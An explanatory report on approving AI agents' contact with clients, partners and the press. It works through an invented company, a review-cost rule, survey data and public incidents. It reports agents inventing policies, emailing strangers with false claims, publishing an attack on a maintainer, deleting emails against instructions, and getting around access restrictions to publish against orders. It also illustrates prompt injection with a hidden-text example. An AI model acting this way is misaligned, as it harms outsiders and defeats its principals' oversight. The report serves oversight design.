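# When an AI agent speaks for a company: approval of its contact with clients, partners, investors and the press

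## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for a company toward outsiders?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a customer database. Companies use agents mostly for internal work, especially writing software, but some have also connected them to channels they use to deal with outsiders, such as the company's mailbox, customer records and newsletter. Such an agent can quote a price to a client or answer a journalist, and the message carries the company's name whether or not an employee has read it. A person normally decides whether to allow such contact, either for each message or for a whole class of messages in advance.

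A language model only produces text, so it acts through *tool calls*. The model writes a structured request, such as to search a database or send an email to a given address, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes the next request, repeating this until the task ends. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Under this definition, what an agent can change depends heavily on its tools. A model with read access to customer records can look up a client's contract, and if it also has a tool that sends email, it can email the contract's contents to the client or anyone else.

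Several parties shape what an AI agent does. An early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, names three: the model developer, who trains the model; the system deployer, who builds the product around it and chooses its tools and standing instructions; and the user, who starts it and sets its goal. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI supplies the model, an application developer adds an interface and an email template for invitations, and a customer tells the assistant what to schedule. The person who receives the invitation is a third party who controls none of these choices.

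An AI agent's *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions it is entitled to act on. For a company's agent, the principal is the company, which gives instructions through the employees it has authorised. An *outside party* is anyone else the agent affects, such as a client, partner, subscriber, investor, journalist or stranger. An outside party can also be a user in the white paper's sense, as when a client types a question into a support chatbot. But the client cannot authorise the chatbot to grant a refund just by asking for one.

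### Drafting and sending

This report uses an invented company, Brackwater Software, as its example throughout. Brackwater sells business software, and its shares trade on a stock exchange. It has 400 business clients, 60,000 newsletter subscribers, several partners that resell its product, and an inbox for press enquiries. Its AI agent can read and send email, read and edit customer records, and use the mailing list.

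Suppose a Brackwater client complains that a report takes too long to load, and an account manager asks the agent to deal with it. The agent opens the client's record, reads the earlier correspondence and writes a reply. The reply is still a draft in a folder, so nothing has changed for the client, and the account manager can correct it or throw it away. Once the agent sends it with one more tool call, Brackwater cannot delete the client's copy, and the client may already be acting on it.

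An *external communication* is any message, post, form or publication by the agent that reaches an outside party. Submitting a form on a partner's website counts, and so does editing a customer record if Brackwater's systems automatically notify the client of each edit. Removing the agent's ability to send email may therefore not stop it from contacting outsiders.

### Answering, replying and starting contact

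The simplest outward-facing system is a chatbot that answers people who write to it. For example, someone might ask on Brackwater's support page whether the basic plan includes phone support. Each conversation reaches only the person who started it. If the chatbot's only tool is a search of the help pages, it can change only what that person believes, though a belief about a price or a refund may matter a good deal. If it can also issue credits, it can move money.

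An agent that replies in an employee's name, or in the company's, takes part in an existing relationship. A client who complained about a slow report may assume that the account manager wrote the answer. The agent can add to half-finished negotiations in the email thread by accepting a delivery date or attaching a file from the customer records. It can also send one client's information to another.

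When an agent starts contact, it chooses the recipients as well as the words. Brackwater's agent could notice that 90 contracts expire next quarter and write to all 90 clients, or offer a journalist an unrequested comment. It could send a newsletter with a wrong price to 60,000 people before anyone complained. The agent also has more freedom over what it writes about than when it is answering a question.

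How closely a person supervises the agent can vary in each of these situations. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles a user can take, ordered from least to most autonomy for the agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Brackwater could let its agent propose outreach to hundreds of clients and have an employee approve every message before it is sent, while its simple support chatbot runs all night unsupervised.

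### Terms for approval

Five terms recur wherever companies set rules for this kind of contact.

- *Escalation* means stopping before an action and passing the decision to a person with authority over it. A client asks Brackwater for a 30% discount; the agent leaves the reply unsent and puts the question to the head of sales.
- *Pre-approval* is permission that the company gives in advance for a defined class of messages, with stated limits. The head of support lets the agent confirm the arrival of any support request, in fixed wording that mentions no dates or prices.
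- An *approval gate* is a point in the software that holds an action until an authorised person, the *approver*, accepts or rejects it. Brackwater's mailing-list tool keeps each newsletter in a queue until the marketing director releases it.
- A *commitment* is a statement that the outside party may hold the company to. "We will fix this by 1 March" is one, even in a friendly email about something else.
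- *Prompt injection* is text from an outsider that the agent treats as an instruction from its principal. An email to the press inbox contains a line in white type, invisible to a human reader, telling the agent to reply with this quarter's sales figures.

Escalation and approval gates can look alike to the approver, since both end with a question on a screen. But an agent escalates only if it recognises that it should stop, whereas a gate holds the message whether or not the agent sees a problem. The difference matters most with prompt injection. An agent that has taken the white text for a genuine order has no reason to ask anyone, but with a gate on outgoing mail, a person would still see the sales figures before they were sent.

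ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), guidance from a professional body for accountants, recommends that every agent have a named human who is responsible for its access and all of its actions. It also suggests asking whether the agent needs email or the internet at all.

### How common outward-facing agents are

Official surveys provide only indirect evidence of how many companies use AI agents to deal with outsiders. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of Canadian businesses had used AI in the 12 months before the second-quarter survey, and 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chat bots, up from 24.8% of AI users a year earlier. These figures imply that about 5% of all businesses used them. But the category includes both simple chatbots and agents, and does not separate those that talk to customers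 from those that talk to staff.

British figures have a similar problem. The ONS, the national statistics office, found that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026. It lists technologies such as large language models and image generation separately, but not agents. *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, does count agents. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly one business in a hundred. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, so the figure is old for this field. In the same survey, 84% of AI-using businesses reported at least some human input into or checking of AI output, and 2% reported none.

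Companies in the United States appear to use AI mainly to help draft what they send to outsiders. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Some 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and 52% of those users applied it in sales and marketing, the most common function and one whose output goes to outsiders. Yet among the tasks for which workers used generative AI, writing or editing was by far the most common, at 85%, and two thirds of firms used AI only to assist with tasks, not to take them over. An employee who polishes a sales email with AI and then sends it is doing something quite different from letting AI handle the correspondence.

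The best source on who uses AI agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed people who build agents about systems already in production or in pilot. Internal employees were the main users of 52% of these systems, external customers of 40%, and other software of 8%. In interviews, teams said they deployed internally first because errors there do less harm and human oversight is easier to get. Even customer-facing systems typically supported an expert who made the final check on the output.

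The 40% comes from a sample that leaned toward the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. The figure also counts an agent's users, who may not be the people its words finally reach. In their case studies, for example, one system helps sales staff with customer care and another helps clinicians get approval from insurers. Both systems have users inside the organisation, but their work ultimately reaches someone outside it.

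IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026. The two leading functions were IT, where 12% were scaling up agents, and knowledge management, where 11% were. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, but the ranking at least fits the other evidence that companies use agents mostly for internal work.

A poll that Dataiku, a seller of AI management tools, commissioned from Harris Poll calls for more caution. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, led with the British result. Wprost's *„AI-Agent sprawl”* reports that the poll covered 685 chief information officers in eight countries in July, and that 31% of them overall, and 53% of those in Britain, said an agent had broken company policy and affected the business or its customers. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*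 adds that another 48% overall had caught the incident before it did any harm. The poll counts customer, financial, compliance and operational effects together, so the 31% cannot be a count of bad messages to outsiders. The answers are also executives' recollections, collected for a company that profits from concern about AI agents.

Together, the surveys suggest that AI agents writing to outsiders without a person in between were still uncommon among businesses overall. They provide much less evidence about large firms, where rates of every kind of AI use are higher.

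### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic studied agents' actions directly, without relying on what people remember and are willing to report in surveys. It sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems had made through its public interface for developers, and used Claude to classify each call from the surrounding context. In this sample, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example was sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

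The number is small largely because it counts individual calls rather than tasks, so it doesn't show that outside contact is negligible. If Brackwater's agent makes 49 calls on each task to read records and old emails, then one to send a reply, only 2% of its calls are irreversible, even though every task ends with a message to a client. The sampling also lowers the number. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents long chains of calls, such as repeated edits to a file. Software engineering made up nearly half of the traffic, while customer service and sales each accounted for no more than a few percentage points.

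The 73% figure for human involvement is an average over all calls, most of them reversible, so it may not hold for customer emails. Anthropic treats it as an upper bound because, when its staff checked the classifications by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figure can also err in the other direction, since a customer's own software may add a later human review that Anthropic cannot see, and some of the recorded actions were probably tests.

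The study is more informative about how people's approval habits change. These data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns that off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). The agent also stopped on its own, and 11% of those stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

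Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise agents by watching their work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against requiring human approval for every action. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for programming, where a user can test code and discard it before release. Anthropic acknowledges in the study that this makes software unusually easy to supervise. Email is much harder to supervise this way. If an account manager at Brackwater has switched off approvals and sees the agent send a client the wrong price, the manager can stop further messages but still has to explain the mistake to the client.

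## Why is a message to an outsider treated differently from internal work?

A company can usually correct a mistake in its own systems before it hurts anyone else. Once a message has gone to a client or a journalist, correcting a mistake in it also depends on that person, and the company may never learn that something went wrong. Most reasons for an agent to ask before contacting outsiders concern how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, so a company can weigh them against the time and effort that asking takes.

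### What changes when a message leaves the company

Suppose Brackwater's agent quotes a client $9,000 for a licence that costs $19,000. Brackwater can send a correction, but the client may already have shown the lower price to its finance director. According to Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message*, Outlook can recall a message only if the sender and recipient have accounts in the same organisation. When Hammack (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum about recalling an email to outside contacts, a moderator replied that this was impossible even if nobody had opened it.

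A message can also create a commitment. A client asks when Brackwater will support a new login system, and the agent reads the development plan and answers that it will be ready by 1 March. In an internal note, that date is a forecast the product manager can change. But a client may turn down a rival supplier because of the date, whether or not the law would hold Brackwater to it. The agent doesn't have to word its message as a promise. Subbarayalu's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* describes a health-care agent that summarised a case and then sent an external message, which its reader took for clinical approval.

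The outsider also never agreed to deal with an agent and has no way to supervise it. Suppose the agent wrongly tells an engineer at a client to switch off a backup job before an upgrade. She does it, thinking the advice came from an account manager she has known for years. A Brackwater employee who received the same advice could have checked the agent's log or stopped the agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of its models' intended behaviour, says they should favour actions that cause little disruption to non-users as well as users.

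An agent knows only what is in its instructions and in the systems it can search. Suppose a Brackwater director agrees by telephone with a partner that neither company will mention a joint product before Thursday. On Tuesday a journalist asks about the product, and the agent finds the finished announcement in a shared folder and confirms it. A colleague who read the draft might have remembered the embargo, but the journalist has no reason to point it out. The agent could also be unaware that lawyers have told staff to stop writing to a client during a dispute, or that a salesperson promised a discount over lunch. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should decline to act, argues that agents typically go ahead in such cases without saying so, leaving no record of what they did not know or what they assumed.

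A message to an outsider can disclose confidential information. Suppose a partner asks which of its customers have contracts due for renewal, and the agent attaches the whole renewals spreadsheet, including the discounts Brackwater gives to other partners. If the agent had sent the file to the wrong colleague, Brackwater could have told the colleague to delete it. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents, describes a user who asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a test database. The agent emails the login details to an outside contractor without asking. The policy in the example requires the user to authorise both the sending and the recipient. Permission to read a file therefore does not include permission to send it, and permission to send it to one person does not cover anyone else.

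Finally, an agent can send the same mistake to thousands of people. An employee writing to 90 clients about their renewals might notice by the third letter that the prices are last year's. The agent can send all 90 letters before anyone reads one, and Brackwater's newsletter reaches 60,000 people at once. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, warns that agents' speed makes it hard to catch unauthorised actions before they cause harm. A wrong price in Brackwater's database could spread through its systems just as fast, but the company could correct it without writing to anyone.

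### A rule for when to ask

Asking costs money and time, so Brackwater needs a way to decide when it is worth it. A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the message contains a harmful error, *r* is the share of those errors that review catches, *L* is the loss if the faulty message goes out, and *c* is the cost of review and delay.

The rule follows from comparing the average cost per message, for a given kind of message, with and without review. Without review, Brackwater loses *p* × *L*. With review, it pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* to errors the reviewer misses. Review therefore saves *p* × *r* × *L* and costs *c*.

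Researchers use similar rules to study when an AI system should hand over a decision. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost to the error cost. This is the rule above with *r* set to 1, because the paper assumes that escalating always avoids the error. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption and lowers the threshold when the reviewer is less reliable, so the agent asks less often. The reviewer in that paper is a stronger model, not a person.

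The table applies the rule to four Brackwater messages. All the figures are invented, and *r* is 0.8 throughout. The last column gives the error rate at which review breaks even, *c* / (*r* × *L*).

| Message | *p* | *L* | Saving from review | *c* | Decision | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-date reply | 1% | $200 | $1.60 | $4 | Send | 2.5% |
| Contract reply | 2% | $50,000 | $800 | $40 | Ask | 0.1% |
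| Newsletter | 1% | $30,000 | $240 | $30 | Ask | 0.125% |
| Press statement | 2% | $500,000 | $8,000 | $150 | Ask | 0.0375% |

Brackwater should send the delivery-date reply unchecked, even though it goes to an outsider and can't be recalled. A wrong date costs about $200 in apologies and rearranged work, but a $4 check would cost more than twice what it saves on average. Reviewing the contract reply saves 20 times what the review costs. The newsletter is worth a $30 check because one check protects all 60,000 copies, with $30,000 at stake in total. The 50 cents at stake per subscriber wouldn't justify that check for a single copy.

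These inputs are guesses, but even if Brackwater has overestimated the losses tenfold, it should still ask about the contract reply, where review would save $80 and cost $40, and the press statement, where it would save $800 and cost $150. Reviewing the newsletter would no longer be worthwhile, because it would save $24 and cost $30.

Shavit and colleagues leave open whether some interactions, such as forming legal contracts, should always require a user's approval. The break-even column suggests that, in practice, a few kinds of message should. To send press statements unreviewed, Brackwater would need an agent that made a harmful error in fewer than about one in 2,700 statements. Establishing that rate would take thousands of error-free statements, and a company of this size might issue a few dozen a year.

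A message can still do harm after it passes review. The press statement carries an average loss of $2,000 from errors the reviewer misses, so Brackwater may decide that saying nothing is better.

*p* is the hardest input to estimate. Brackwater would do better to estimate it from past messages of the same kind than from the agent's own confidence, because an agent that has never heard of the embargo will be confident about its reply to the journalist. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from a bad escalation policy depends on how well the agent's estimated chance of success matches reality, and identifies confident errors as the main way such a policy fails. The embargo also affects *r*, because an approver who doesn't know about it will not catch the error however carefully she reads. Press statements should therefore go to someone who knows what the company has agreed to keep quiet.

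### Why the same rule supports pre-approval

Checking every delivery-date reply costs more than it saves, but sending them all unreviewed loses an average of $2 each. Pre-approving a template is cheaper than checking each reply. The head of support spends $150 reviewing one template, with fixed wording and a space for the date, and the agent uses it for 1,000 replies. The review then costs $0.15 a message and saves $1.60, so it recovers its cost after 94 replies.

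This calculation assumes that reviewing a template catches the same 80% of errors as reviewing each message, which is probably too high. The head of support can remove the word "guaranteed" from the template, but she can't see that the agent will fill in the wrong date for one client. Still, at $0.15 a message, the review needs to prevent only 7.5% of the losses to be worthwhile. Limits on the agent can prevent more losses, for example by allowing it to use only dates from the delivery system and making it stop if the client mentions a contract.

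Pre-approval also protects the reviews that matter. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could make them confirm everything out of habit. Suppose an account manager has to approve 200 delivery dates a day along with three contract replies, and starts to skim. If the share of errors she catches falls from 80% to 40%, the average saving from reviewing each contract reply falls from $800 to $400, a loss not included in the $4 cost of each delivery-date check.

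*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building agents, takes the stricter position that irreversible actions, including sending emails, always warrant approval. If that means approving each email separately, the delivery-date replies are a counterexample. The advice is much easier to defend if approving the template counts as approval.

### Three objections

Employees also send bad emails, often without anyone checking them first, so agents shouldn't be treated as uniquely unreliable. The rule applies to both. If an account manager makes harmful errors in 2% of her contract replies, a second reader is worth $40 for hers too, and many companies do require a second signature on large contracts. But the numbers that go into the rule differ. The account manager may have been at the lunch where a colleague promised the discount, and she makes her mistakes one email at a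 time. If Brackwater's records eventually show that the agent makes fewer harmful errors than she does, the company should review the agent less.

Delay is harder to deal with, because some of the harm falls on the client. Studies that estimate the cost of review can omit this harm. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculated the cost of human review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay. For Brackwater, *c* must also include the harm done by waiting, which can reverse the decision. If an overnight wait for a contract reply would cost $1,000 in lost goodwill, *c* rises to $1,040, more than the $800 that review saves.

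Instead of waiting until morning or sending contract terms unread, Brackwater can have someone on call, or let the agent send a pre-approved note that says when the client will get an answer. It can also move the check earlier in the work. In an experiment for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them, because an early mistake could otherwise force a complete restart. This suggests that someone should approve the client list and the prices before the agent writes 90 renewal letters, although the experiment doesn't show that checking is faster than not checking.

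The third objection is that some internal actions, such as deleting Brackwater's customer database, are worse than almost any email. Subbarayalu, a consultant at PwC, puts sending external messages at a level where a named person must approve them, but puts deletion one level higher, where only a person may take the final step. IMDA lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments together as irreversible actions that may need approval.

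IMDA also describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems. Dayos's controls on internal work therefore range from almost none to a complete ban.

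Anthropic's study of tool calls provides similar evidence. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and automated meeting reminders averaged 1.7, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. These are a model's estimates, but the order is plausible.

The objection is right about internal actions, and Brackwater should require approval before the agent deletes the database. But that is no reason to drop approval for contract replies, since reviewing them saves the same $800 whatever happens to the database.

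### Is "external" the right dividing line?

"External" is mostly a proxy for other factors. The cost rule has no term for whether the recipient works at Brackwater, but irreversibility, commitments, leaked information and repetition all increase *L*, and missing context increases *p*. In IMDA's risk assessment, access to external systems makes an agent's errors more serious, because data can leak out, and more likely, because text from outside can contain prompt injections.

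When a message lacks these features, it matters little that the recipient is an outsider. An automatic note confirming that Brackwater has received a support request can hardly hurt anyone. An internal message can also have most of these features. If the agent wrongly tells all staff that their department is closing, many will have read the email before anyone recalls it.

Lack of consent is harder to reduce to a cost. Suppose the engineer who switched off the backup job loses work worth $3,000 to her employer, blames herself and never complains. Brackwater loses nothing, so if *L* covers only Brackwater's own losses, the rule gives it no reason to check such advice. Yet she carried a risk she had not accepted, from a system she could not supervise. *L* should therefore include losses to outsiders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also treats effects on other people as a reason for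 scrutiny, separate from reversibility.

Even if her losses are counted, the engineer could reasonably object that nobody told her she was dealing with an agent. That objection has force even when the advice is correct and she loses nothing. Brackwater could respond by telling clients when an agent is writing and giving them an easy way to reach an employee, rather than by having a person approve each message. Someone who opens a clearly labelled support chatbot has at least chosen to talk to one. Sending a message to an outsider is therefore a reason in itself for disclosure and care, but a weak reason for approval unless one of the other problems is also present.

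The proxy is still useful because software can check it easily. A mail server can recognise an address outside Brackwater's domain, but deciding whether a sentence is a commitment takes judgement, and an agent that fails to recognise a commitment will not ask for approval. The check is imperfect, since a contractor may have a company address and a shared mailbox may forward its contents to a partner. But requiring approval for outgoing mail also closes a loophole that Shavit and colleagues describe, in which an agent that is not allowed to take an action emails a person and persuades them to take it.

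Brackwater's best default is therefore to hold every message to an outside address unless it is of a kind that someone has approved in advance. IMDA similarly recommends blocking new kinds of action that no approval policy covers. Replies about delivery dates can go out on the approved template, but if a client responds by asking to change the contract, a person must approve the agent's next reply before it goes out.

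## What has gone wrong when agents reached outsiders without approval?

The best-documented cases come from a software start-up, a non-profit experiment, a hobbyist and two organisations that test advanced models. They became known because they happened in public or the people responsible reported them. A wrong email to a single client usually stays private, so these cases show how such mistakes happen but not how often. In some cases nobody had made a rule against the message, while in others a rule existed but the agent lost it, acted against it, or had tools that could do more than their owner knew.

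### Nobody had made a rule

Cursor is an AI programming assistant made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, customers found that switching between computers logged them out, and some asked support why. A bot signing itself "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy. The email, as quoted by eWeek, described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the bot had made up the policy.

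Cursor had authorised the bot to answer customers by putting it on its support desk. Neither report mentions anyone checking its answers about policy. The bot's reply was easy to believe because it explained a real fault. Goldman reported that customers were cancelling their subscriptions, and eWeek reported that some had threatened to, but neither gave a number. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then wrote on Reddit that customers could use several machines and that the reply had come from a bot. Cursor refunded affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies.

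Air Canada's chatbot had earlier described a refund policy that did not exist. That error led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which is covered in the next section.

The agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, chose their own recipients. Sage gives each agent a computer, internet access and a Google account, and sets the group open-ended goals. In autumn 2025 these included reducing global poverty and creating a popular daily puzzle game. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account, by Tekofsky, reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

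One charity, Heifer International, turned down the agents' tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. In later emails, the agents went further and claimed that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. A person reading those emails alongside Heifer's refusal would have seen the contradiction, but the agents sent them without human review.

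On Christmas Day, a Claude agent in the AI Village project had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. It found an email address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, in public code records and sent him a thank-you note. Pike responded furiously in public. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced the email through the project's published logs and found that the agent had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning. AI Village's summary, quoted in *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* (It's FOSS), described hundreds of unsolicited emails, as well as complaints from two more recipients.

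Sage gave the agents email accounts and their goal but no rule about writing to strangers. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said the team had not really considered this until then. The team then told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and Binksmith said it should probably have done so when they were working on the poverty goal.

The email Pike received was clearly labeled as coming from an AI system, and he didn't complain about its accuracy. Willison argues that mistakes are irrelevant, because only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. The case shows a limit of disclosure, since Pike could see the label only after the email had reached his inbox. A company can meet Willison's objection without reviewing each message if a person approves in advance the list of people with whom an agent may start a correspondence.

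Agents have continued to write to strangers. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails he had received that month. In Schneier (2026), *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, one sender describes itself as a Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It lists three rules from its operator, which forbid it to use the operator's identity, to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and to claim to be human. If the email is genuine, the operator's listed rules covered fraud but did not restrict emailing strangers.

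In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word article accusing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, of prejudice. Shambaugh had rejected a change the agent proposed, because matplotlib requires a person's involvement in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent posted a link to the article under the rejected code. Its anonymous operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work.

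The operator came forward about a week later. In the account Shambaugh published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down and, in cruder words, not to be obnoxious. It did not require a person to read anything before publication. The operator's replies also gave the agent standing permission to answer people without asking.

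Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. Willison (2026) thought an agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an operator could just as easily have told it to. If the operator ordered the article, this was deliberate harassment, and an approval step under the operator's control would not have prevented it.

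The article harmed Shambaugh. He wrote that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, as the site later admitted. The agent published an apology but left the original article up. Its operator kept it running for six days after the attack, and its account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

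### The rule dropped out of the agent's context

A language model works from a limited amount of text, called its *context*. When a long task exceeds this limit, the software around the model may replace older text with a shorter summary, a step called *compaction*. An instruction that the summary leaves out no longer affects what the agent does.

This appears to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent, which ran on the same OpenClaw software as MJ Rathbun, began deleting hundreds of emails and carried on when she told it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut it down.

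Yue said that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction.

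The accident reached no outsiders, but an agent could in the same way lose an instruction not to send messages. Suppose a Brackwater account manager asks the agent to write 90 renewal letters and not to send any until she has read them. The agent reads 90 contracts, its context fills up, and the summary keeps only the instruction to deal with the renewals. A trial with five contracts would not reveal the problem. An approval gate in the mail system would still hold the letters.

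OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which suggests that Yue's problem was not unique to OpenClaw.

### The agent disregarded the rule

The same OpenAI report describes an agent that published its results against a clear instruction. OpenAI was using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, to test a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After finding a better training method, the model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour getting around the restrictions on its outside access, then published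 the method on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model that another company was testing. No one appears to have been hurt, and the other entrants benefited.

The contest's instructions had an effect similar to a prompt injection, although nobody had written them to mislead an agent. They were addressed to every entrant, and the model followed them instead of an order from its principal. Business agents often encounter instructions like these. For example, a partner might post a notice on its website telling suppliers to upload their current price list by Friday. If Brackwater has told its agent to keep prices internal, the agent must recognise that the partner has no authority to change that.

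Repeating OpenAI's instruction more forcefully would probably not have been enough, because the original was clear and the model also broke through a technical barrier. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. A company that switches its agent to a more persistent model should therefore retest its restrictions, even if the old model never got past them.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to keep to instructions and added a monitor that examines a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI ran these tests itself and notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same unwanted action in each replay.

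### The tool allowed more than its owner knew

An owner may give an agent access for one purpose without realising what else the agent can do with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that were given internet access to download software and used it to press a real open-source maintainer to accept their code.

AI Village had a similar difficulty stopping its agents from writing to strangers. Willison realised that switching off their email accounts might not work, because any agent with a web browser could sign up for free email elsewhere. He had first thought that this would work better than telling the agents not to write to strangers.

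In September 2026, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had looked up FBI contacts in the user's connected Gmail account and emailed them without asking. Hindustan Times, which reported the claim in *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, could not verify it, and the original post has been removed from Reddit. The remaining evidence is screenshots of a conversation in which ChatGPT appears to admit sending the email. Even if the screenshots are authentic, a chatbot's description of what it did is much weaker evidence than the mail account's records.

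A company can check its own permissions without settling whether this happened. Suppose a Brackwater employee connects the agent to the press inbox so that it can summarise enquiries. If the connection also lets the agent send mail, the agent can answer journalists, whether or not she intended that. Read-only access would remove that risk with little downside.

### Correction and a human contact

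A company whose agent has misinformed outsiders should tell all of them plainly what was wrong and what is true. Truell's post about Cursor explained both, but only Reddit readers would have seen it. A customer who believed Sam's email and didn't use Reddit could have cancelled without learning that the policy was invented. So Brackwater should correct emailed mistakes by email, even if it also posts a public statement.

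If the mistake is public, the correction needs to appear with the original, or the original should be taken down. MJ Rathbun apologized in a separate post, so someone who followed a link to the attack could easily miss the apology.

The company may also need to contact people who never received the message. AI Village's agents told other organisations that Heifer was using a tool, when Heifer had rejected it. Tekofsky mentions no correction sent to those organisations or to Heifer. If Brackwater's agent tells a journalist about a joint product before the agreed date, Brackwater should call its partner at once, because the partner may otherwise learn of the leak from the newspaper.

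To make these corrections, a company must know what its agent sent and to whom. Willison could follow the email to Pike almost minute by minute because AI Village keeps and publishes detailed logs. Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity on GitHub, which is one reason he could give only probabilities for who was behind the attack.

The outsider also needs to reach a person with the authority to put things right. At first, Shambaugh had no one to ask, because nobody had claimed the agent. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The email to Pike named AI Village but was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. A company's agent should write in the company's name and give the contact details of an employee who can deal with complaints.

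That employee should also approve the correction. If the agent apologises on its own, as MJ Rathbun did, the outsider receives another message that nobody has checked.

### Notice, and OpenAI's delay in Australia

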